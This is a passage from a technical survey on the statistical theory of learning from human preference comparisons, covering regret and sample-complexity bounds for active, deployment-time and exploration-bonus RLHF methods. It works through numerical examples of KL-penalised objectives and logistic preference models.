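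The regret bound of Li and colleagues gives a final gap of Õ(d√(κ/T)), the same order as for active collection. In the worst case, serving users well while learning therefore increases that gap by only a constant factor. However, this guarantee holds only on average, whereas the one from active collection holds at every prompt. A deployed learner with little regret could still lose 9.2 on the unusual prompt in the example of Das and colleagues.

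The guarantee also applies to a random round, not the last one. Developers would normally keep the latest model, which has learned from the most data. Low total regret does not prove that this model is good, because a poor estimate in the final round adds at most R to that total.

### When prompts follow no fixed distribution

The regret theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts, because its proof bounds the loss separately in each round. Random prompts are needed only to turn the regret bound into a guarantee for a final policy.

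Suppose a system receives 5,000 homework questions followed by 5,000 legal questions, and learns each subject after a few dozen rounds, so its regret is small. Half of its stored rules date from before the first legal question. If these rules lose 2 units on every legal question, and future prompts are evenly divided between the subjects, then a rule chosen at random has an expected gap of about ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5. Dividing regret by T would suggest a gap close to zero.

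Keeping the latest policy solves this problem, but doesn't help if legal questions begin only after learning has stopped. Regret counts only losses on the prompts that arrived, in the order they arrived, so a learner that has received no legal questions has no regret on them, however badly it would answer them. An active learner that can choose its prompts would request feedback on legal questions in advance.

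### What saving regret costs the final choice

In the worst case, both kinds of learner reach a gap of about the same order. On a particular problem with clear differences between the responses, an explorer can do much better. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves this for a learner that chooses repeatedly among a fixed set of options and observes their rewards. The tighter the limit on the regret it accumulates, the larger the smallest gap it can achieve in its final choice. For long experiments, trying all options equally often is therefore a good benchmark. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, states the relationship as

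final gap ≥ exp(−c × regret)

for some positive constant c.

The same relationship holds in the running example, although the learner sees only preferences. Suppose the learner has already ruled out A and 200 users remain. It could show B and C to the first 21 users, then give everyone else two copies of whichever response won more often. It would then pick B by mistake about 1.2% of the time, and its expected regret would be about 12.6. If it instead showed B and C to all 200 users, the regret would be 100, but the chance of a mistake would be below 1 in 100 billion.

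After m comparisons, the chance of choosing wrongly falls roughly like exp(−0.12m). Those comparisons add m/2 to regret, so the chance falls roughly like exp(−0.24 × regret). A learner whose regret grows only logarithmically can therefore reduce its final gap no faster than some power of T, while one that explores throughout can reduce it exponentially.

This is consistent with the conversion from regret to gap. The inequality above concerns one fixed problem as the number of rounds grows, while the bound of order 1/√T must hold for every problem, including those where two responses are so close that neither kind of learner can tell them apart quickly.

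The better approach depends on how the company will use the policy. If it freezes the policy after 200 users and then serves a million more, a 1.2% chance of losing 1 unit on each gives an expected loss of about 11,500 units. Losing an extra 87 units to exploration is then clearly worthwhile. If the system keeps learning, it can correct the mistake later, so there is less reason to explore heavily at the start.

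### Asking only when the answer could matter

In stream-based learning, the system asks only some users for a comparison. Two methods use different rules to decide when to ask, and both have guarantees on regret and the number of questions.

In Sekhari and colleagues' method, the learner keeps a set of preference functions consistent with the answers so far. If they all imply the same best response to the current prompt, the learner gives that response without asking. Otherwise, it shows two of the candidate best responses and asks for a comparison. After the 99 comparisons of B with A, for instance, the candidates would be B and C, so the learner would ask.

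At first, when the learner asks for a preference, it samples the two responses uniformly from the candidates. Once its estimated regret reaches a threshold, it switches to probabilities that favour the apparent best response. Each other response has probability 1/(A + γg), where A is the number of responses, γ is a positive setting and g is the response's estimated loss. The apparent best gets the remaining probability. With estimated losses of 2, 1 and 0 and γ = 20, responses A, B and C have probabilities of about 2%, 4% and 93%. The learner samples the two responses independently, so both are C in about 87% of these rounds.

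*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* uses an uncertainty threshold, Γ, of the kind introduced earlier. The learner draws one response at random, pairs it with the response whose advantage over it could be largest according to the ellipsoid, and applies the threshold to that pair. When it asks for a preference, it replaces the first response with one drawn from a policy that gradually shifts towards responses with high optimistic estimates.

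Both methods benefit from a reward gap Δ. This is the smallest amount by which the best response beats a worse one, over all prompts. In the running example, Δ = 1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and κ, the guarantees are:

| | Sekhari and colleagues | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that count | Both | First only |
| Prompts | Arbitrary | Independent, from a fixed distribution |
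| Regret | Smaller of √(AT) and A²d/Δ | d²/Δ |
| Questions | Smaller of T and A³d²/Δ² | d²/Δ² |
| Must know Δ in advance | No | Yes |

Neither d²/Δ nor d²/Δ² contains T, so after some point the learner makes no more mistakes and asks no more questions. This is because every response worse than the best one loses at least Δ. In rounds without a question, the first response loses at most 2βΓ, by the same kind of argument as before. If the learner sets Γ so that 2βΓ is below Δ, that loss must be zero.

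Each question also multiplies the determinant of V by at least 1 + Γ², so the limit on the determinant's growth allows at most about d/Γ² questions. With Γ of order Δ/√d, this is about d²/Δ² questions.

Counting the second response as well would change the result, because that response is random. If the system showed two responses even when it wasn't asking for a preference, their average regret would grow in proportion to T. A real product could show just one response when it isn't asking. Users would then see random responses at most about d²/Δ² times, and the total regret with both responses counted would be of that order instead of d²/Δ.

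In Sekhari and colleagues' bound, d measures how complex the preference functions are, so their method isn't limited to fixed features. Specifically, d is the length of the longest possible sequence of comparisons in which each answer could still surprise a learner that knew the earlier ones, and it is small for linear rewards. The weakness is the bound's dependence on A. With 16 responses per prompt, A³ is already 4,096, and the bound is useless if A counts every text that a language model could write.

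### What happens without a clear reward gap

The condition on Δ is implausible for text. If the running example also had a response D, nearly identical to C but with a reward of 1.99, Δ would fall from 1 to 0.01. That would multiply d²/Δ by 100 and d²/Δ² by 10,000, yet a user who received D instead of C would lose only 0.01 in reward. A learner that has to know Δ also has no obvious way to find it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* suggests trying several values, but in deployment each trial would involve real users.

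Sekhari and colleagues' method is more robust, since its regret never exceeds order √(AT) even when Δ is tiny. They also prove a bound for the case where only some prompts have close responses. For any ε, let T_ε be the number of rounds in which the best response leads by at most ε. The regret bound has one term proportional to T_ε and another that depends on ε instead of Δ. The bound on the number of questions includes the term T_ε²/A. If 1,000 of 100,000 prompts have close responses and A = 16, this term alone is 62,500, more than half the number of rounds.

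Sekhari and colleagues show that any learner with the best possible worst-case regret must ask a number of questions proportional to T on some problem where Δ is about √(A/T). Asking selectively still helps when all but a few prompts have a clearly best response.

The term d²/Δ² also grows with the dimension d. With 4,096 features and Δ = 0.1, it is about 1.7 billion before constants. These results explain how a system could eventually stop asking, but they do not predict that it would do so within a realistic number of conversations.

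### What an individual user can expect

Regret is a total, so many different distributions of losses can produce the same regret. A regret of 500 over 10,000 rounds could mean that everyone loses 0.05, or that 250 people lose 2 each and everyone else gets the best response.

Early users are likely to bear more of the regret. If regret grows exactly like √T, the first quarter of users account for half of it, and the first 1% for a tenth. They help improve the responses that others receive later, but may never return to benefit themselves.

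People with unusual questions are also at a disadvantage. Learning to answer a prompt that only one user in 10,000 sends does little to reduce total regret, and the learner may still be exploring when that user arrives, no matter how long the system has been running.

When a guarantee holds with 95% probability, the 95% is the chance that the ellipsoid contains θ*, not the share of users who get good responses. If the ellipsoid doesn't contain θ*, the error can affect a large share of users at once. The theorems also assume that everyone's answers follow the same reward function, and that this function doesn't change over time or in response to what the system has shown.

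The proof also gives bounds that are more useful for individuals. Before showing a pair, the learner can calculate that the first response loses at most βs and the second at most 2βs. A developer could set a limit and use a trusted default response whenever these bounds exceed it. But the learner would then get no comparisons on the prompts where its uncertainty is greatest, so it might keep using the default on them indefinitely, and the regret theorem would no longer apply.

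## Sampling from the current model, with and without an exploration bonus

The theorems on active and deployment-time collection require a search over all possible texts, which nobody can do, so developers have the current model write both responses and ask people to choose between them. This method finds a good response only if the model happens to write it. Some theorists therefore add a bonus that pushes the model towards responses it has rarely produced, while others prove that the model's own randomness is enough. Both groups use a KL penalty, and whether the bonus is needed depends largely on how strong that penalty is.

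### The penalised objective and its best policy

Let J(π) be the penalised objective from the account of DPO, which is the average reward minus α × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The policy π_α that maximises J is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/α), so an extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at α = 1 and by 148 at α = 0.2. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their rewards are again 0, 1 and 2.

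| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy at α = 1 | Best policy at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 35% | 0.2% |
| B | 1 | 39% | 61% | 21% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 4% | 79% |

If the reference model writes both responses, only about 2% of pairs include C. How much this matters depends on α. If a learner knows the rewards of A and B but wrongly puts C's reward at 0, the same as A's, the policy that is best under its estimate falls short of the maximum of J by 0.026 at α = 1 and by 0.31 at α = 0.2. The loss is small at α = 1 because the penalty is so strong that even a fully informed learner would rarely give C.

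Developers tend to choose weak penalties. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites penalty weights α of about 0.01 to 0.02 as the best for InstructGPT. These values mean little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving α.

### Sampling from the latest policy

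*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* analyses iterative collection in which each new policy maximises J under a reward model fitted to all the answers so far. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that, for linear rewards, this procedure needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the maximum of J. This matches the rate for active collection. However, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, class the procedure as one that relies on the model's randomness to explore, and point out that the guarantees for such methods get worse when the reference model covers good responses poorly.

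The running example shows how sampling can fail. If the first batch contains 50 pairs from the reference model, there is a 37% chance that none of them includes C. If the learner then estimates the rewards of A and B correctly and leaves C's at 0, its next policy at α = 1 gives C 0.6% of the time, so about one pair in 84 includes it. At α = 0.2, the next policy gives C only 0.017% of the time, or in about one pair in 2,900. Weakening the penalty therefore makes C more valuable but the learner less likely to find it.

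Xie and colleagues prove that this can last a very long time. They study online DPO, which repeats DPO on a growing dataset and samples both responses from the latest policy. For any α below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8α)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the maximum of J. That is about 260 rounds at α = 0.02 and 134,000 at α = 0.01. The same holds for DPO with large batches and for DPO on a fixed dataset.

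The exponential arises because the reweighting multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/α) when its reward is higher by 1. Such a response can make up a large part of the best policy even if its reference probability is only about exp(−1/α). Finding it by chance then takes about exp(1/α) samples, which is about 150 at α = 0.2 and 485 million at α = 0.05.

### Adding optimism to DPO

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round the current policy writes one response and the reference model writes the other. After a person has compared them, the next policy minimises

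ω Σ log π(a′ᵢ | xᵢ) + total DPO loss on all comparisons so far.

Here a′ᵢ is the reference model's response in round i, and ω sets the strength of the bonus. The new term is lower when the policy gives little probability to the reference model's responses.

Suppose people have compared only responses A and B so far. The DPO loss then doesn't constrain the probability of a third response, C, which is how DPO could fail on a fixed dataset. XPO uses this freedom to explore. Reducing the probabilities of A and B by the same factor lowers XPO's new term without changing the DPO loss, so probability moves to C. With a fixed dataset, nobody would check whether C is good enough to justify its higher probability, but here the policy soon generates C and a person compares it with another response.

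This is a form of optimism, as one can see by writing out the gap. For the best policy π_α, the quantity r(a) − α log[π_α(a)/π_ref(a)] has the same value for every response to a prompt, and averaging it over prompts gives J(π_α). For any other policy, let

e(a) = α log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − r(a)

be the error in the reward that the policy implies. Leaving out the prompt, some rearranging gives

J(π_α) − J(π) = average of [α log π(a′) − α log π_α(a′)] + average of [e(a) − e(a′)],

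where a comes from π and a′ from the reference model. The bonus term estimates the first average, apart from a constant, and the DPO loss keeps the errors in the second one small on past comparisons. Minimising both together therefore comes close to minimising the gap itself. The formula also explains why the reference model writes one response in each pair, since e(a) − e(a′) is an error about exactly that kind of comparison. Xie and colleagues warn that if both responses came from the current policy, the algorithm could fail to explore at small α, even with a reference model that has good coverage.

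The data show that the errors are small on responses from past policies, but the formula needs them to be small on responses from the new one. Xie and colleagues bridge this difference with the coverability coefficient,

C_cov = the smallest value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(a | x)/μ(a | x),

where the largest ratio is over all candidate policies, prompts and responses. Coverability measures whether some single distribution could cover every candidate policy. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution or sample from it. If the candidates include policies that always give A, always give B and always give C, the uniform distribution covers them with a ratio of 3. The reference model's own ratio is 100, because it gives C only 1% of the time. When C_cov is small, new policies cannot go on for long giving high probability to responses that all earlier policies neglected.

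The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a penalised gap of at most order

(M + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov log(NT/δ) log²T / T).

N is the number of candidate policies, R is the range of the rewards, and M is the largest absolute value of α log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] over all candidate policies π and responses a. The factor e^(2R) comes from one-sided preferences, not from the difficulty of exploring. The bound contains no exponential in 1/α, and M is about as large as R for natural classes of policies. One can therefore let α shrink as T grows and obtain a guarantee for the unpenalised reward.

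The theorem assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the candidate policies include π_α, and that each action has a predictable effect, as when a model appends a token to its own text. The last assumption excludes conversations in which a person's replies are random. The learner must also set ω using C_cov, which is unknown for a language model and may be enormous, since its only general upper limit is the number of possible responses. The guarantee applies to the best of all the policies produced along the way, so the developer needs further data to identify that policy. Minimising the new loss is a non-convex problem, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as α approaches zero.

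Cen and colleagues proposed a similar method, Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), in the same week. As Li and Yan describe it, VPO fits an explicit reward function r by maximising

log-likelihood of the answers + ω × (highest value of J under r − average of r over a calibration policy).

Among reward functions that fit the answers about equally well, the learner thus favors one under which some policy would do very well. The calibration policy has the same purpose as the baseline v in the pessimistic method. Without it, the learner could raise the bonus indefinitely by adding a constant to every reward. VPO then computes the best policy for the fitted r and samples both responses from it. Xie and colleagues consider VPO's guarantee weaker than theirs, since it covers only linear contextual bandits and still depends exponentially on the penalty strength.

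### Bonuses that lead to the wrong comparisons

Li and Yan object that these methods can favour a response because it is uncertain, but then compare it with a response that does not help reduce that uncertainty. In their first example, one response has reward 1 and two poor ones have reward 0. The reference model gives all three equally often, so there is a 4 in 9 chance that the first pair contains only poor responses. In that case, the good response has not been compared with anything. VPO's calibration policy gives the good response more than half the time, and the bonus measures rewards relative to that policy, so it measures them mostly relative to the good response. The most optimistic estimate then puts the good response as low as the limits allow and at least one poor response as high as they allow.

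The next policy therefore almost always gives poor responses. Comparing them with each other doesn't show how they compare with the good one, so the next estimate is just as wrong. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least 0.5 below the maximum of J for exp(R/α)/2 rounds. With R = 1 and α = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. If the calibration policy always gave a poor response, the same bonus would push the learner towards the good one, but a developer would have to choose that policy before knowing which responses are good.

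Li and Yan's second example shows that learning can also fail when the second response is drawn from the calibration policy, as in XPO, which uses the reference model as that policy. In the example, a common response has reward 0, and two rare ones have rewards R and R − 2. The reference model gives each rare response with probability 1/κ, where κ now measures rarity and is not the non-linearity coefficient. The common response loses almost every comparison with either rare response, so these comparisons do not show which rare response is better.

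For α up to 1, Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, a gap of at least 0.01 lasts for the smaller of κ and e^R/2 rounds. The gap can be much larger. When the policy splits its probability evenly between the two rare responses, as it does in the proof, the gap is about 0.93 at α = 0.1. The example doesn't contradict the XPO theorem, because the failure lasts at most e^R/2 rounds and the theorem's bound already contains e^(2R). It is an objection to VPO when penalties are weak and to XPO when rewards have a wide range.

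Li and Yan's own method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and uses the current policy as the calibration policy for the next update. As the policies improve, the learner stops making comparisons with poor responses that always lose. For a single prompt with K responses, the regret on the penalised objective is at most

(τ + κ^α T^((α+1)/(α+2))) × a polynomial in K, R and log T.

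The condition is that whenever people prefer one response to another by odds of at least τ, the reference model produces the first at least 1/κ times as often as the second. In the running example, τ = 1 and κ = 60 satisfy this, because C is a sixtieth as likely as A. The factor κ^α is then 60 at α = 1 and 2.3 at α = 0.2.

Regret grows like T^0.55 at α = 0.2 and T^0.67 at α = 1, instead of √T. Li and Yan conjecture that any bound without exponential factors must grow faster than √T, but they don't prove it. Their theorem also omits prompts, and its bound is polynomial in K, which makes it useless when K counts all possible texts. Its advantage for deployment is that both responses come from policies whose losses are part of the regret, so counting both barely changes the result. In XPO, the reference model always writes half the responses, and XPO's theorem does not count them.

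### A bonus based on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the earlier bonuses are hard to estimate because they are averages over responses from particular policies, while the learner has only a limited history of comparisons. A few unlucky answers can lead the policy to stop producing a type of response, and the bonus may not bring it back.

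Their method, DEPO, uses the matrix V again. It represents each response as the average of a frozen language model's last-layer outputs, reduced to 512 dimensions. For each pair of responses, it computes an uncertainty b, which is β times the norm of their feature difference under V⁻¹. The bonus that Li and colleagues use in deployment has the same form. Adding b to the reward difference implied by the policy gives an optimistic estimate of the true difference. DEPO's bonus is the average preference probability under this estimate, so a policy scores well if its responses might plausibly win. DEPO maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus ω times this bonus.

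The theorem assumes linear rewards and bounds preference regret, which is how much more often the best policy's response would beat the comparison response than the learner's own response would. In general, regret is at most of order d√T, apart from logarithms, a term for the number of candidate rewards and a factor exponential in the size of the weights. The penalty strength α does not appear in the bound. Zhang and colleagues present a second bound, of order √(dT/γ), as an improvement for tasks where the comparisons vary by at least γ in every direction of feature space, but apart from constants and logarithms it is never better than the first. They assume that feature differences have length at most 1, so the variation over all d directions adds up to at most 1. Therefore γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

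The version that Zhang and colleagues train also differs from the one they analyse. To avoid sampling new responses for each update, it computes the bonus only on past comparisons. The uncertainty b is then a fixed number for each pair, so it affects the policy only through the slope of the logistic function. Since that function is steepest at zero, a large b can reduce a pair's influence instead of increasing it.

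With Llama-3-8B, α = 0.03 and a reward model in place of human annotators, three rounds of training gave a win rate of 92.8% on general prompts, compared with 91.2% for DPO without a bonus and 91.6% for XPO. Sampling one response from the reference model, as recommended in XPO's theory, gave a slightly lower win rate than sampling both from the current policy. These differences are tiny compared with the exponential advantage possible in theory at such a small α. The lower bounds rely on there being an excellent response that the reference model almost never writes, and few such responses may have existed for these prompts.

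### Why a strong penalty can replace the bonus

The case against bonuses begins with the observation that small errors in estimated reward lower the penalised objective J very little. In the running example at α = 0.2, underestimating C's reward by 0.1 lowers J by 0.0049, and underestimating it by 0.05 lowers J by 0.0011. Halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter because the policy's probabilities change smoothly with the estimate and J is flat near its maximum. Without a penalty, the policy jumps from one response to another when their estimated order changes, and an error of size ε can reduce expected reward by a full ε.

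After t comparisons, estimation errors are typically of order 1/√t. Losses proportional to these errors add up to about √T over T rounds. Losses proportional to the squared errors are of order 1/t, so they add up to only about log T, and the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the maximum falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2025) proved one such result, which Ji and colleagues summarize as requiring on the order of (C²/α² + 1/(αε)) log N observations, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage and can be arbitrarily large, so the fast rate applies only once the data cover all the relevant responses. *Sharp Analysis* also proved that the log N/(αε) term is unavoidable.

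*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removed that coverage condition without adding a bonus. In each round, the learner fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and samples one response from the best penalised policy for that estimate. The other response comes from the reference model. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, later improved the analysis of the same algorithm. For Bradley–Terry preferences, they prove a penalised regret of at most order

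(1/α) e^(2/α) log T log(NT/δ).

The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability. The true reward function must also be one of the N candidates.

The penalty takes the place of exploration because it keeps the policies similar enough that past data cover the new policy's responses. The loss in a round is at most 1/α times an average squared error in the estimated rewards, measured on responses from a policy of the same reweighted form. Reweighting changes probabilities by a limited amount, so two such policies never differ by a factor of more than e^(2/α) in the probability of any response. The error on new responses is therefore at most e^(2/α) times the error on past responses. The error on past responses falls like 1/t, and summing over T rounds gives a bound of order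 log T on the total loss.

The earlier bound for greedy sampling contained the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep making large prediction errors on a class of reward functions. For linear rewards with d features, the elliptic potential lemma bounds this dimension at order d log T. Wang and colleagues replace it with log T. Their bound still depends on d, because the logarithm of the number of candidate functions needed to approximate linear rewards accurately grows in proportion to d.

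The factor e^(2/α) is 7.4 at α = 1, about 22,000 at α = 0.2 and more than 10⁴³ at α = 0.02. Some exponential of this kind is unavoidable, given Xie and colleagues' lower bound for online DPO. A learner with a bonus can avoid it. According to Ji and colleagues, a 2025 method called KL-UCB achieves logarithmic regret without it by adding an uncertainty bonus to each estimated reward before computing the policy. KL-UCB observes numerical rewards, but Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for preferences, with regret of order

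the smaller of D/α and √(DT),

where D is the eluder dimension and the expression leaves out logarithms.

Greedy sampling has the better bound when e^(2/α) log T is smaller than D. With 4,096 linear features and rewards between 0 and 1, that means α above roughly 0.24, ignoring constants. Below that value the bonus gives a better guarantee, and the difference grows exponentially as α falls. Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a small simulation with three prompts, three responses, five candidate reward functions and numerical rewards. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than KL-UCB under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret when the penalty was very weak. The simulation illustrates the theory, but it is too small to indicate the penalty below which the bonus would work better for a language model.

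For the simplest case, a single prompt with K responses and numerical rewards, Ji and colleagues nearly determine the lowest penalised regret any learner can guarantee. If α is at least √(K/T), KL-UCB has regret of at most order (K/α) log²T, and no method can guarantee less than order (K/α) log T. If α is smaller, the best possible order is √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit. With three responses and 30,000 rounds, the threshold is α = 0.01.

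### Fast rates towards the penalised optimum

All of these fast rates measure the distance to π_α, which can itself be far from the policy with the highest reward. In the running example, π_α has an average reward of 0.70 at α = 1 and 1.79 at α = 0.2, while always giving C would have an average reward of 2. A learner that used π_α from the first round would have no penalised regret, but its ordinary regret over 10,000 rounds would be about 13,000 at α = 1 and about 2,100 at α = 0.2. Ji and colleagues also note that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

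Following π_α instead of always giving the best response a* loses at most α log(1/π_ref(a*)) in average reward. This is because always giving a* has a penalised value of r(a*) − α log(1/π_ref(a*)), the penalised value of π_α is at least that high, and its average reward is at least its penalised value. The bound is 4.6α in the example, and 69α if a* is a text with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰. In the second case, a developer would need α to be about 0.00014 to guarantee an ordinary gap of at most 0.01 this way, and the bound for greedy sampling is meaningless at that α.

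Shrinking α as data accumulate does not give logarithmic ordinary regret either. If α falls like 1/√T, the penalised optimum approaches the best policy fast enough to add only about √T to regret. But the factor 1/α in the penalised bounds then grows like √T, so the total has the same order as without a penalty.

Whether the penalised optimum is the right target depends on the penalty's purpose. A developer may want the model to stay close to the reference, for instance because the reward model is unreliable on unusual text. A logarithmic bound then describes progress towards the actual goal. If the penalty is only there to stabilise training, users care about the reward, and the ordinary measure is more informative.

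Greedy sampling's logarithmic regret guarantee is also limited when users see both responses, because it covers only the one from the learned policy. The other always comes from the reference model, whose value at α = 0.2 is 0.72 below the maximum of J in the example. Counting those responses would make regret grow in proportion to T, so the guarantee suits paid annotators better than users of a live product.

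### When no candidate reward function is right

The bounds above assume that the true reward, or the best policy it implies, is among the candidates. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study what happens when it is not. Let ζ be the error of the best candidate reward function at the prompt and response where it is most wrong. For an optimistic learner with numerical rewards between 0 and 1, they prove a penalised regret of at most order

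(1/α) × (D log(NT/δ) + Tζ²).

The first part is the usual bound, which grows logarithmically with T. The second grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average loss per round never falls below order ζ²/α. With ζ = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is 0.01 at α = 1, 0.05 at α = 0.2, and 0.5 at α = 0.02, which is half the range of rewards. A weaker penalty therefore makes the guarantee more sensitive to a wrong reward class, as well as making exploration harder.

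More data cannot remove this loss, because the learner's function is already about as good as its class allows. If the class forced the estimate of C to be 0.1 too low, a learner in the running example at α = 0.2 would lose 0.0049 in every round, or 49 units over 10,000 rounds. Because the error is squared, small errors add little loss, and halving ζ with a better feature map would reduce the permanent part of the bound to a quarter of its size.

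The learner needs to know ζ, because the algorithm adds it to the uncertainty bonus to keep its estimates optimistic. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses and using a standard method to select among them, which adds some overhead. Their condition is also strict, since a reward model that is accurate almost everywhere but badly wrong on one strange text has a large ζ. They leave preference feedback to future work, so this theorem gives no corresponding guarantee for a learner that sees only comparisons.

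## One-sided preferences and the size of the constants

When one response is much better than another, almost everyone prefers it, so asking one more person adds little information. Their preferences show which response is better, but hardly by how much. This often happens with questions that have a single correct answer, and it is why the earlier bounds include the factors κ and e^(2R).

### How much one answer is worth

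The information that a comparison provides about a reward difference Δ is the slope of the logistic function, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). The inverse of this slope is

1/σ′(Δ) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ).

After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is roughly √(this number / n).

| Reward difference Δ | How often the better response wins | Inverse slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
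|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 | 2.2 million |

With a reward difference of 5, the better response loses about 67 comparisons in 10,000, and with a difference of 6 it loses about 25. A learner with 100 answers will often see no losses in either case, so it can't tell the two apart. A loss changes the estimate a lot, but losses are too rare to make up for how little the learner gets from the predictable answers.

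The non-linearity coefficient κ is the largest inverse slope that the norm bounds L and B allow. Reward differences are at most 2BL, so Li and colleagues bound κ by 2 + exp(2BL) + exp(−2BL). The bound is about 9.5 if BL = 1 and 22,000 if BL = 5.

κ depends on what the learner assumes as well as on the true rewards. In the running example, no true difference exceeds 2. But a learner that knows only that the weights have norm at most √5 must allow for differences of up to 3.2, which makes κ about 26. If it allows a norm of 5 to be safe, κ rises to about 1,200, although people's answers are the same.

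### From κ to √κ

Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds for the three settings depend on κ as follows. Li and colleagues attribute the earlier deployment-time bound to a 2023 paper by Saha and colleagues. In the first row, u is the average feature vector of the best policy minus the baseline.

| Setting | Earlier bound | Bound of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, final gap | κ√d × (‖u‖ under V⁻¹), from Zhu and colleagues | √(κd) × (‖u‖ under V⁻¹) |
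| Active, final gap | d√(κ/T), from Das and colleagues | d√(κ/T) |
| Deployment-time, regret | κd√T, from Saha and colleagues | d√(κT) |

Errors shrink like one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so with a bound proportional to κ, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error grows as κ². At κ = 22,000, replacing κ with √κ in the bound reduces that factor from about 485 million to 22,000.

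The variance of an answer and the curvature of its loss both equal σ′(Δ), so a comparison with little curvature also has little noise. The older analysis incurs the full κ because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. It assumes that the answers are as noisy as when the two responses are equally good, and that the loss function is as flat as when one response almost always wins.

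For n comparisons of one pair with a difference of 5, the summed gradient has a standard deviation of √(n/150) and the curvature is n/150. The error is their ratio, √(150/n), or about 12/√n. Replacing the standard deviation with its maximum, √n/2, as in the older argument, gives 75/√n.

The newer analysis measures distances with a matrix that gives each comparison its own slope,

H = λI + Σ σ′(z·θ)zzᵀ,

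with θ taken from the learner's estimates. In this local norm, the distance from the estimate to θ* is of order √d, with no κ. The factor √κ appears only when one translates the result back to V, because V can be up to κ times as large as H. A developer with a fixed dataset can skip that step and use H directly. If people compared only A and B, whose rewards differ by 1, the true inverse slope is 5.1, so the uncertainty grows by a factor of 2.3 instead of √26, or 5.1.

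If every comparison in a fixed dataset really has a reward difference of 5, no analysis can remove the error of √(150/n). An active learner could ask about closer pairs, but the uncertainty rule doesn't favor them. Suppose two pairs depend on separate weights, one with a reward difference of 0 and the other with a difference of 5. The rule in the theory picks the pair with the larger norm under H⁻¹. Each answer about the one-sided pair reduces its norm very little, so the learner keeps returning to it. Ignoring λ, the norms stay equal only if about 97% of the questions go to the one-sided pair, even though a few answers are enough to show which of its responses is better.

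### Updating the estimate from one answer

The one-pass estimator of Li and colleagues stores only the current estimate θ̃ and the matrix H. When a new answer y arrives for a pair with feature difference z, the update has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on this answer, g = (σ(z·θ̃) − y)z.
2. Compute the local Hessian, σ′(z·θ̃)zzᵀ, and add η times it to H, where η is the step size. Call the result H̃.
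3. Move the estimate to θ′ = θ̃ − ηH̃⁻¹g.
4. If θ′ has norm greater than B, replace it with the closest allowed point, measuring distance with H̃.
5. Add σ′(z·θ)zzᵀ to the old H, this time with the slope at the new estimate.

Steps 3 and 4 together are a form of online mirror descent. They minimise

g·θ + (1/2η) × (θ − θ̃)ᵀH̃(θ − θ̃)

over the allowed weights. The first term favours weights that fit the new answer better. The second penalises movement, especially in directions where earlier answers were informative, so it stands in for the discarded data.

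For example, if θ̃ starts at (0, 0) with H = I and η = 1, and B beats A, the gradient is (−0.5, 0) and the slope is 0.25, so the first weight moves to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The slope at 0.4 is 0.24, so the first diagonal entry of H becomes 1.24. If A wins the next comparison, the same steps move the weight to −0.004. Refitting to one win and one loss would give exactly 0.

An earlier method by Faury and colleagues (2022) keeps the exact loss on the newest answer. Its update has no closed-form solution and takes on the order of log t operations in round t. Li and colleagues replace that loss with a quadratic approximation, so the number of operations per round doesn't grow with the number of samples. Refitting by maximum likelihood takes on the order of t log t operations, because each of about log t optimisation steps goes through all t comparisons, and it requires storing them all.

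The one-pass method saves the most computation when a learner updates after every answer. Over 30,000 rounds, it takes 30,000 gradient evaluations, while refitting each time would take several billion. With a fixed dataset, the developer fits the model only once, so the saving is only a factor of about log T.

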